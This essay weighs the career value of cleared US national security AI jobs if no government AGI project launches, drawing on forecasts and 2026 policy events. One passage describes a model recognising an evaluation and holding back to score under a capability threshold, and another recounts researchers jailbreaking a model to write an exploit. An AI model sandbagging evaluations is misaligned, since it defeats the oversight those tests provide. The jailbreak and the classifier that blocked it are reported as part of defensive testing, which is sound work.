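# The value of national security AI careers if no government AGI project is ever launched

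## What is the bet behind taking a cleared AI job early?

National security AI careers are jobs working on artificial intelligence in or around the US military, the intelligence agencies and the government's weapons laboratories. Many require a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI take these jobs because they expect the US government to start its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they want to be inside when it does. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Companies currently build the most advanced AI. If that never changes, the main reason for taking the job disappears, and the career is worth only what it can achieve while companies lead AI development.

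A researcher who tests AI models for dangerous behaviour might work at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) or at a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. She can stay there or move to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the Defense Department (which President Trump renamed the Department of War in September 2025), or one of the Energy Department's laboratories. One of these laboratories, Los Alamos, where physicists built the first atomic bombs, now has a National Security AI Office. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), all of Los Alamos, argued that defence plans made before capable machine intelligence existed cannot by themselves protect the country from AI-enabled threats, and outlined immediate changes at the nuclear laboratories.

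A cleared role is a job that requires a security clearance, which only US citizens can get. Most intelligence work requires TS/SCI (top secret, sensitive compartmented information) clearance. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, found in *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) that the lower Secret level typically takes several months and that TS/SCI can take from six months to over a year. A clearance is also a form of career capital, which consists of the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help a person do more in later jobs. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers with social impact, notes in *The US AI policy landscape* (2025) that holding a clearance makes a person more competitive for other cleared roles.

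### The argument for going in early

The researcher has to choose before any project exists, so the case for moving now rests on a forecast. It has four premises:

1. The state will take over the development of AGI.
2. It will do so suddenly and in secret.
3. People whom the government has already cleared and come to trust will shape the project.
4. Anyone who waits outside until it starts will arrive too late.

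The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the takeover were slow and public, a researcher could wait to apply until she saw it coming. If the government staffed the project with company employees, her years in an agency would have given her little advantage. Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together a 24 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

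### Where the expectation came from

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in the Silicon Valley AI scene had discussed a Manhattan Project for AI for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea into the mainstream. In June 2024 he published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of the essays, *The Project*, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

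Aschenbrenner expected politics to change quickly around 2026 or 2027, when something would alarm officials in Washington, perhaps a model that helps novices make bioweapons or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies. The government would then react as it did to Covid in March 2020, when Congress went within weeks from near indifference to appropriating more than a tenth of GDP. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner thought that a private company probably could not protect a model's weights, the numbers that amount to a copy of it, against the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and that security alone was nearly enough to make a government project necessary.

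The Manhattan Project is a weak precedent for a sudden start, though. By Aschenbrenner's own account, Einstein's 1939 letter to the president led to a committee and about $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Outsiders had time to join, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who came from a university and went on to run Los Alamos.

In November 2024 the idea gained official backing when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put it first in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*. The Commission urged Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. It asked for broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating", which gives a defence programme priority with suppliers. The recommendation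 contains no safety measure. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed it, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had largely left the method to the executive branch.

In a May 2025 talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall said the country had perhaps 1,000 days to prepare. He raised nationalisation as a contingency and asked technologists to join the government "in positions of authority" rather than as advisers.

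None of this committed the government to anything. The Commission can only make recommendations, and Aschenbrenner's dates were one person's forecast. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports estimates from eleven forecasters and policy experts, who put the chance of a government-led project at about a third, assuming the AI in question arrives in the US by 2035. The comparison with the bomb is also still disputed. Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

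### Who would shape a project

Even if the government does launch an AGI project, people with clearances may not run it. Aschenbrenner pictured a core team drawn from the AI companies, whose researchers would be vetted as they joined, with much the same small San Francisco circle working at the new site. If he is right, the best place to wait for the project is a frontier developer. His essay did the most to spread the expectation of a government project, but it gives rather little support to people who take cleared jobs early because they expect one.

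It is also uncertain whether a government AGI project would be secret. Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the research without hiding the project's existence. Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, whereas his essay suggests Senate confirmation for key officials. A project costing trillions would also be hard to hide from Congress, which would have to fund it. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) goes further and calls for an open, civilian-led programme modelled on Apollo, which took about the same share of GDP each year as the Manhattan Project (0.4 per cent). Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, argue that a secret military project would feed public suspicion and push China into a race that the United States might lose. Many of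 the key people in an Apollo-style programme would probably not need a clearance.

The better argument for having insiders is that the plans contain so little detail. The Commission asked for money, speed and priority, but somebody in the government would still have to write the contracts, appoint the overseers and decide how much testing is enough. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) identifies seven features that could make a project under direct government control less dangerous. An official who understood them could do a lot in the first weeks, when few others would understand them.

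But this favours officials with some authority, and a researcher who takes a junior post now may still be junior when the moment comes. In its career review *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI policy, because reaching a senior role usually takes a long time. It has also recommended few Defense Department roles because of their significant potential for harm.

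### What counts as no project

A government AGI project is a programme to build AGI that a state directs and controls, whether the work happens in a state laboratory, a consortium or a contractor's facility. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used a stricter test in the forecasting workshop behind *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Under that test, the government must decide whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and it must acquire the finished model so that it can deploy its copy as it sees fit.

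Two hypothetical cases show what falls short of a government-led project. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and can force a halt if the president sees a danger, but it never does, and the company trains and releases the model as it likes. In the second, the government stays out of the training, but a law requires the company to hand over a copy of any model with certain military uses. A combination of the two could count as a government-led project.

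Heavy regulation fails the test because the company still chooses what to build and keeps what it has built. A large contract fails it when the government is only a customer. On 27 February 2026 the Defense Department completed an agreement to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. In *OpenAI-DoW Deal* (2026), Kara regards this as a structural shift towards state-integrated oversight. That may well be right, but the government is still buying models that a company develops for its own reasons. In June 2026 President Trump spoke warmly of a public partnership in AI companies, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). Part-ownership would not by itself give the government the authority to start and stop training runs.

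A contract can pass the test even if the company picks the data and runs the machines, as long as officials hold the formal power to start and stop the work and the government gets the model. Kuiken's version is a borderline case because the Commission's word "acquiring" suggests that the government would get the model, but it is unclear from the recommendation whether officials would hold that power.

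In a private-frontier future, companies keep building and owning the most advanced AI, however much the state tests, buys or restricts it. The state could still be strong. The essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* says that nationalising the AI companies is too clumsy to be realistic, but that governments have many other ways to take control, some of them informal.

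If a company builds AGI under its own authority, the bet is lost even if the state later buys it or starts a rival effort, because the development that the early entrant hoped to shape is over. Until then, nobody can tell whether a government project will never come or just hasn't come yet. Aschenbrenner's prediction has a deadline, the end of 2028, but most versions of the expectation have none, so a person could wait inside an agency for a very long time without learning that she was wrong.

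### Which premises survive without a project

If no government AGI project is ever launched, the claim that the state will take over AGI development is false, but it can be replaced by the weaker claim that the state will matter a great deal even if companies do the research. People argued about this well before Aschenbrenner's essay. In an online question session with Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, one participant doubted the value of government AI careers. The participant argued that governments don't need to master AI to have AI-based weapons because they can buy them from contractors, unlike with nuclear weapons. The participant also argued that competition between nations is otherwise mostly economic, and that a government that wants growth should invest in domestic AI firms rather than build up its own capabilities. Finally, the participant suspected that people in effective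 altruism had noticed the link between AI and war as one more reason to work on AI, and had not reached it by asking how best to prevent war.

Garfinkel replied that he felt fairly positive about such careers. Even if private firms kept funding and doing most of the research, he expected governments to become much more active once serious security threats emerged, especially if safety failures grew more damaging. Some remedies, such as binding safety rules and international agreements, also require governments.

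The reply is persuasive about governments but does not dispute the doubter's main point about where the research happens. It also gives no particular reason to choose a job that requires a clearance. Binding safety law comes from Congress, where staff need few formal credentials. The 80,000 Hours guide *Working in US AI policy* (2019) was similarly broad. It said the US government was likely to be a key actor, "whether directly or indirectly", and called the path high-risk and high-reward.

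Without a government project, AGI development stays in the companies and there is no secret launch to catch, but the state can still act abruptly. Kara recounts that the Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI immediately after designating Anthropic, a rival developer, a "supply chain risk" and ending its existing agreements with that company. Some consequences of such decisions occur on classified networks, where only cleared people can see them.

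Without a government AGI project, a trusted insider may influence what the government tests, buys or forbids, but she doesn't help decide whether a training run goes ahead or whether a model is safe enough to release. The developer makes those decisions, and the colleague who stayed there is closer to them.

The fear of arriving too late is almost as well founded without a government AGI project. 80,000 Hours describes "policy windows", short periods in which a crisis makes large changes possible, and warns that people who switch to an issue only when the window opens may miss it. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and getting a TS/SCI clearance takes at least four times as long. LawAI found that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. The crises it had in mind, such as the theft of a model's weights or an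 AI-assisted cyberattack, can all happen while companies lead AI development.

LawAI proposed an alternative to early entry that could also address that delay, a national AI reserve corps. The government would clear experts from companies, universities and nonprofits in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods. If Congress or the White House created such a corps, a researcher could keep her safety job, hold a clearance and be available within days. She would still lack the working relationships that officials build over years in the same agency.

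## How likely is a government AGI project?

The most careful estimate comes from a three-hour online workshop held by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney wrote up in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. They invited 26 people from a list of 82, and eleven attended. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy whose experience included the Defense Department, an Energy Department laboratory, the CIA, the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

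Participants first made their estimates alone. They then read each other's estimates and reasons, looked at data on past inventions, argued, and gave a final estimate. Anderson-Samways and Delaney averaged the final estimates and did not press for a consensus.

The question was about "AIR-10", an AI system that makes research on algorithms and model designs ten times faster. In principle, one could test for it by giving some research teams ten weeks without any AI made after 2022 and others one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which team was which. AIR-10 is close to what Aschenbrenner meant by AGI, but it might arrive some time before AI that can do nearly all intellectual work.

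On average, participants gave a 34 per cent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10 system. The figure assumes that the system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, so it leaves out futures in which another country builds it first or nobody builds it by then. Several participants also thought the government might care more about later and more powerful systems. The workshop would count a state project that began after AIR-10 but before AGI as "no project", yet someone who had been waiting inside an agency could still benefit from it. For that person's purposes, 34 per cent may be a little low.

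On average, the policy experts put the chance of a government AGI project at 40 per cent and the forecasters put it at 28 per cent. The experts know the government better, but some of them have worked in the agencies that would run a project and may overrate what those agencies can do. Good forecasters have beaten subject experts on questions about the coming year, but there is much less evidence about their accuracy over a decade, so their record is only a weak reason to prefer the lower number.

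The participants were all very unsure. Each gave a range that they were 90 per cent confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The average range ran from 11 to 61 per cent, and three hours of discussion did not narrow it. Participants' first estimates closely predicted their final ones (R² = 0.9), which suggests that they disagreed about how to weigh the evidence and were not simply missing facts that others had.

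The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups. The government led 78 per cent of the megaprojects (those costing more than 0.1 per cent of GDP), 63 per cent of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57 per cent of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40 per cent of the general-purpose technologies and 23 per cent of the notable AI models. A statistical tool that gave all five groups equal weight put the chance of a government-led project at 59 per cent. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but their final average stayed 25 points below the tool's. That discount seems reasonable, because the government's share was lowest among the AI models.

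### Who would build it

The 34 per cent is the sum of five kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Chance | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | Two or more laboratories, private or public, under government coordination |
| Single contractor | 9% | One company that signs a contract willingly |
| Government laboratory | 4% | One state laboratory from start to finish |
| Nationalised company | 4% | One company at first, then a state laboratory |
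| Legally compelled company | 3% | One company, acting under a legal order |

A project that a state laboratory carries out from start to finish accounts for only 4 of the 34 points. Four participants thought these laboratories were too far behind the companies in computing power and talent to catch up. Some of those 4 points still cover scenarios that rely on company staff, in which the government first nationalises a company, or bans private AGI research and hires the people who lose their jobs.

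If the government hires a contractor or compels a company (12 points together), the company's own employees train the model. A consortium could consist entirely of state laboratories, but the participants who expected a consortium did so because the expertise is spread across private firms and the government would not want to favor one of them. In most of these cases, company staff would build the model, and a cleared official would be more likely to supervise them than to work on it herself.

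Which agency someone joins also matters. Participants gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project if there were one. Experts put the chance at 53 per cent and forecasters at 40. Four participants reasoned that national security would be the main motive for a project, so a security agency would probably house it. However, the Energy Department has more high-performance computers than the Pentagon, and military control might exclude the many foreign researchers at the leading companies.

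Multiplying 34 per cent by 46 per cent gives about a 16 per cent chance of a project under military or intelligence control. Somebody who joins the NSA to be in place for such a project is relying on roughly that chance, although a civilian project might recruit people with security clearances from other agencies.

The estimate also weakens the general case for going in early, which depends on four premises. If a state takeover has a 34 per cent chance and each of the other three premises has an illustrative 70 per cent chance, the chance that all four hold is about 12 per cent.

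### What past inventions suggest

A separate study estimated how often the US government had controlled important innovations in the past. It defined control as the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying a technology. By that definition, the government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 innovations between 1886 and 2023, or 28 per cent. The counts include fractions because several parties developed some of the technologies together.

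The rate of government control was 35 per cent during the world wars and the Cold War and 19 per cent in other years. It was 38 per cent for projects that would cost over a billion dollars at today's scale and 24 per cent for cheaper ones. Giving the expensive projects three times as much weight, since AGI will probably be expensive, raised the overall rate to 31 per cent. But the government controlled only three of the eight expensive projects, so one more or one fewer would change the rate for that group by 12.5 percentage points. The study found no clear decline in government control over time, which counts against the common view that the government no longer runs projects like the Manhattan Project.

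Critics have also questioned how the study coded government control. One reader objected that it coded the aeroplane as wholly private, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. The reader made the same objection about the decoding of the human genome, since the government had started the Human Genome Project and largely funded and directed it. The author replied that the relevant inventors of the aeroplane were the Wright brothers, who had no government ties. The reader answered that, by that reasoning, the government could never control AI either, because the inventors of neural networks worked with minimal government involvement.

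The reader has a point, because the data mix first breakthroughs with later large-scale development, and AGI looks more like the second. If the two disputed cases counted as full cases of government control, the rate would rise from 28 to 35 per cent. The author accepted that the coding was imperfect but thought it reasonable to mix stages, since nobody knows which stage will be decisive for AGI.

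The study's results are fairly similar to the workshop's, but the two are not independent. Anderson-Samways compiled the study's cases, and the workshop's data included the same three categories of technology. The results differ more on who finishes the work. In the study, contractors completed only 22 per cent of the innovations that the government controlled, and government employees completed the rest. The study counted the Manhattan Project's scientists as government employees because they worked mainly for the government during the project, whatever their previous jobs. An AGI project might absorb company researchers in the same way, in which case even a "government" workforce would consist largely of people who had never held a government job before.

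### What Metaculus forecasters expect

The newest forecasts are on Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can enter predictions. Around mid-2026, the median forecast from 91 forecasters was that a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project towards AGI would launch on 19 February 2028. The middle half of the forecast ran from July 2026 to July 2033. At the end of 2024, the median on the Metaculus question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* had been May 2028, with an 18.5 per cent chance of no launch before 2050.

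This looks much more favourable to early entrants than the workshop's 34 per cent, but the question is looser. It concerns only whether a project is launched, not whether it finishes first or at all, and its title does not limit it to the United States. Metaculus forecasters gave only an 11 per cent chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project, and an 87 per cent chance that it will be part of a for-profit corporation.

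The two forecasts are compatible if many people expect a government to start a project but companies to build AGI first. The same platform's median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, less than three years after the project's expected launch. A researcher who joined such a project would at least work in a large state programme, but companies would still make the decisions about the first AGI.

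The 11 per cent covers any government, including China's, so the figure for a US project should be lower. It also comes from a self-selected crowd that published no reasons for it, whereas the workshop used a precise definition and recorded its arguments. The workshop's estimate deserves more weight, but the gap is large enough to put 34 per cent nearer the top of a sensible range than the middle. For career planning, 10 to 35 per cent seems a fair range for the chance that a US government project builds the first AGI.

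### Why the government might leave AGI to companies

The simplest reason to doubt that a government will launch an AGI project is that companies are already trying to build AGI with their own money. Two workshop participants said the state therefore has no need to legally force a company to do what it is already doing.

A rival state effort would also be very expensive. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* estimates that a year of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak would be about $122 billion today, and on the scale of Apollo's peak about $244 billion. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that agencies had committed just over $5 billion to the largest recent federal AI effort, the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads. That is about 4 per cent of one peak Manhattan year, and it pays for using AI in 278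 research projects, not for a race to AGI. Congress would have to fund the rest. One workshop participant noted that a consortium might need coordination but no government money, which helps to explain why it was the favourite.

Four participants thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Political alarm would have to come while the system was still in training, and a tenfold gain in research speed is unlikely to frighten the public. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a finished system once it saw the system's strategic value.

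The government also has less drastic ways to get what it wants than launching its own AGI project. In 2024 Cheng and Katzke called this "soft nationalization". They expected officials to gradually increase their control over AI companies as security concerns grew, using a combination of many legal and commercial tools, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. For example, Title I of the Defense Production Act, which the government used during the Covid pandemic, lets the president make a company put government contracts first. A company under this pressure still owns its model and mostly decides how to train it.

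Cheng and Katzke deliberately gave no probabilities, and their argument has a gap. If the government used enough levers together, the result could meet the workshop's test for a government-led project without an announced takeover. Gradual control would then lead to a government project, which an official already in government would have helped build. The argument is much stronger against a sudden takeover than against state control in general.

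Some would also oppose government ownership on principle. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees the present calls as a familiar reaction, since every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for central management. His opposition shows that a president who wanted to nationalise would have to fight part of the free-market right, though the historical pattern does not show that the demands are wrong this time. Employees could also resist. One workshop participant thought that many would resign in protest, which would destroy much of the value of what the state had taken.

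### What could make it act

The argument for a government project starts with security, as Aschenbrenner's did. One workshop participant thought that contractors would probably protect a model less well than a government laboratory would. Secrecy is another reason for a project, because companies release models to get customers, and a state that wanted to hide a capability would need a say in what they release.

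The risk of theft alone is not a convincing reason for the state to build AGI, though, because the government can require stronger security, or help provide it, and leave the company in charge of the research. A government project becomes much more attractive if officials also think the companies are building the wrong things, for instance because they put paying customers ahead of military uses.

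Rivalry with China is the more powerful motive. Three participants said a project would become more likely if China seemed close to matching or overtaking American AI, and five said that an adversary's breakthrough could lead Washington to compel a company to act. Such a shock would also weaken the argument that a project would cost too much, because the defence budget is large and has support in both parties. Most of the 34 per cent probably depends on such an event. This is a problem for people who enter the field early, because a project started in an emergency would recruit whoever was most useful at the time.

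Congress has so far shown little sign of wanting to move first. The best-known official call for a project is the US-China Commission's 2024 recommendation, but Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* casts doubt on how much thought went into it. The article says the passage reads like an insertion, in a style unlike the rest of the Commission's report. If that is right, the recommendation is better evidence of one commissioner's determination than of a settled view in Washington.

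### Stakes and seizures in 2026

In June 2026, Trump talked of a partnership in which the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and this made public ownership much more respectable. Lichtenberg reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made a similar case only days before, and that Trump's own voters were increasingly uneasy about AI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate shares to one version, a "Public Wealth Fund", that Sanders wanted to go further, and that Anthropic stayed out.

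By the autumn Trump was distinguishing between nationalising AI companies and taking shares in them. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, described a TIME interview in which Trump said no when asked whether he would nationalise the leading AI companies. Asked about shares, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5 per cent stake in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

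Trump's model was the government's 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which he praised as an investor would, for the money it had made. A profitable stake might even make a takeover less likely, because seizing the company or slowing its work would cut the value of the government's shares.

The calls for outright nationalisation came from the left. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 30 October 2026) argued that a technology this dangerous could not stay in the hands of a few oligarchs. Many readers took the column for a bailout proposal, partly because France had paid owners heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Three days later, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) explained that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to nationalise the companies.

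Ackerman was trying to make the American left comfortable with nationalising industries, and did not predict that it would happen soon. Ackerman's motive also differs from Aschenbrenner's. Ackerman distrusts the AI industry partly because it is embedding itself in the security state, so a government that nationalised it for Ackerman's reasons might not want intelligence officials to run it.

Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. A few days later, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new group on superintelligence, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The appointment makes it a little easier to imagine intelligence agencies controlling a future AGI project, but the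 group is not itself such a project.

The workshop took place before all of this. Trump's refusal bears most directly on the nationalised company, which accounted for 4 of the 34 points, and his general reluctance to coerce the industry makes legal compulsion less likely too. His refusal hardly affects the consortium and the willing contractor, which together accounted for 23. It also won't bind the president who takes office in January 2029. If the Metaculus date for general AI is right, a successor who wanted a project would have less than two years to beat the companies.

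## What do security agencies do while private firms build frontier AI?

Trump's administration had been deeply involved in the leading AI companies' work for months before he said he would not nationalise them. In June 2026 it set up a programme to test models before release, forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, and told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. A specialist with a security clearance can therefore find plenty of work without a government AGI project, both in restraining risky AI and in speeding up its military and intelligence use.

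The work falls into five functions. The table draws on Trump's June orders and on *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technology experts in federal offices.

| Function | Who acts | What goes in | What comes out | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | NSA, Treasury, CISA, CAISI | Early access to a new model | A score and a decision on whether the model is a "covered frontier model" | Yes at the NSA, not for some work at CAISI |
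| Restricting release or export | Commerce Department, White House | A report of a danger | An export-control order or an informal request | Depends on the post |
| Buying and deploying | Defense Department, intelligence agencies | Commercial models | Contracts, terminations, rules of use | Yes for classified networks |
| Guarding against spies | NSA, Treasury, CISA | Threat reports, software flaws | Warnings, joint tests, help with vetting | Yes at the NSA, not in parts of the Treasury |
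| Tracking foreign AI | Intelligence agencies, CAISI | Secret reports, published foreign models | Assessments for policymakers | Yes for intelligence, not for some work at CAISI |

### Testing models before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others.

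A developer can ask for that decision while it is still building the model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, get early access. The company and the government choose those partners together. Public release would come after that, so officials may have more than a month to examine a model before everyone can use it.

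All of this is voluntary, and the order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The label only determines which models the government asks to see, and doesn't certify that they are safe. The test also covers only hacking, so it leaves out most of what researchers on deception or loss of control study. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks.

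She could still improve the test. A model that recognises a test and holds back will score lower than it should and might fall below the threshold. Someone who has worked on this problem would know to train the model briefly on the task and see whether its score jumps. She could also argue about where to set the threshold, because a high one would exempt nearly every model.

Few people outside the government could catch a mistake in either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before cleared officials decide. The order makes three agencies design the test together, so the NSA director has slightly less power than the criticism suggests. But the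 secrecy makes a competent insider more valuable, because an error that the staff miss will probably go uncorrected.

The Commerce Department already had a body for this kind of work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has voluntary agreements with frontier developers and a mandate to lead tests of capabilities that matter to national security, including biological ones. Yet the June order gives its parent agency only a consulting role. Horizon reports speculation that some testing may move to the NSA or the Energy Department's laboratories, while OpenAI and others in the industry want CAISI to keep a central role.

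For someone choosing a career, it matters a lot which agency ends up doing most of the testing. Some of CAISI's work is unclassified, whereas the NSA generally requires a full clearance, often with a polygraph. If most testing moves to the NSA, specialists will need a clearance to do it, and people who got one early will have an advantage even though companies still build the models. Some of the Energy Department's work is also unclassified, but in 2024 it and Anthropic ran the first test of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

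### Restricting release and export

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration took a much harsher step against a model already on sale. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had also given Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *They screwed us*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June to warn that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards.

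The next day, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

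Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government also had Amazon's report and could have checked this comparison. If the comparison is right, the directive kept almost nothing dangerous from foreigners.

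A safety specialist in the Commerce Department could have run that comparison before the letter went out, perhaps within hours, if she had the report and access to the other models. The result might not have changed the decision, though, because officials had concerns about Anthropic that a test could not resolve. The administration had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's warning, which a source close to the company denied. One source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be for Anthropic to change its attitude so that everyone felt "safe, secure and happy".

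Technical staff played a larger part in ending the ban. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But the directive's formal purpose was to stop foreigners from using the models, which a better classifier does not do, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with that concern.

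The government can also hold back a model without a legal order. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at the administration's request. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later.

### Does this amount to licensing?

In August, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though he conceded that no single step created one. The ban on Anthropic's models showed every other developer what might happen if it refused a "voluntary" request, and two weeks later OpenAI complied with one.

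In a longer analysis published by the legal publication Lawfare in October, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) kept the label "de facto licensing" but stressed how little outsiders knew. The administration had reportedly finished its framework for pre-release access in early August but had still not published it. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. By then the watchdog group Protect Democracy had gone to court for information about it, as Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

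Just Security, another legal publication, argued by contrast that the June order could not have created mandatory licensing, because that would require a statute and the courts would quickly stop any attempt without one. This argument is persuasive about the order, but the Commerce Department then relied on export controls, which the order never mentions, and Anthropic complied within hours even though it disagreed.

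"Licensing" still suggests something more orderly than what happened. A licensing office publishes criteria, takes applications and treats similar products alike. The administration showed that it could stop a release, but did not show that it would follow any rule in doing so. In June, Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary and the result the worst version of a licensing regime.

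The value of a specialist inside government depends on how officials oversee frontier AI. Under a real licensing system, the people who design the tests would influence every major release. When officials act case by case, the people a cabinet secretary listens to have the influence, and a junior tester may not hear of a decision until it is public.

### Buying and deploying models

The third function mostly has the opposite effect. On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is directed at the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and gave the agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. Small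 Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

In May, the Pentagon set up a task force to get more people using GenAI.mil, its own generative AI platform, as Collins (2026) reported in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*.

NSPM-11 also changes what a supplier may do once the military depends on its model. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that troops rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. No commander wants a supplier to switch off a system during an operation, but under this rule a developer that finds a dangerous fault in its model may need official permission to fix it. A specialist who helped write these contracts could add a fast route for safety fixes, which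 few contracting officers would think to include.

Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year for certain reasons, including testing. If an agency broke with a developer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in February, a safety official could press for a waiver so that the government could keep testing that developer's models.

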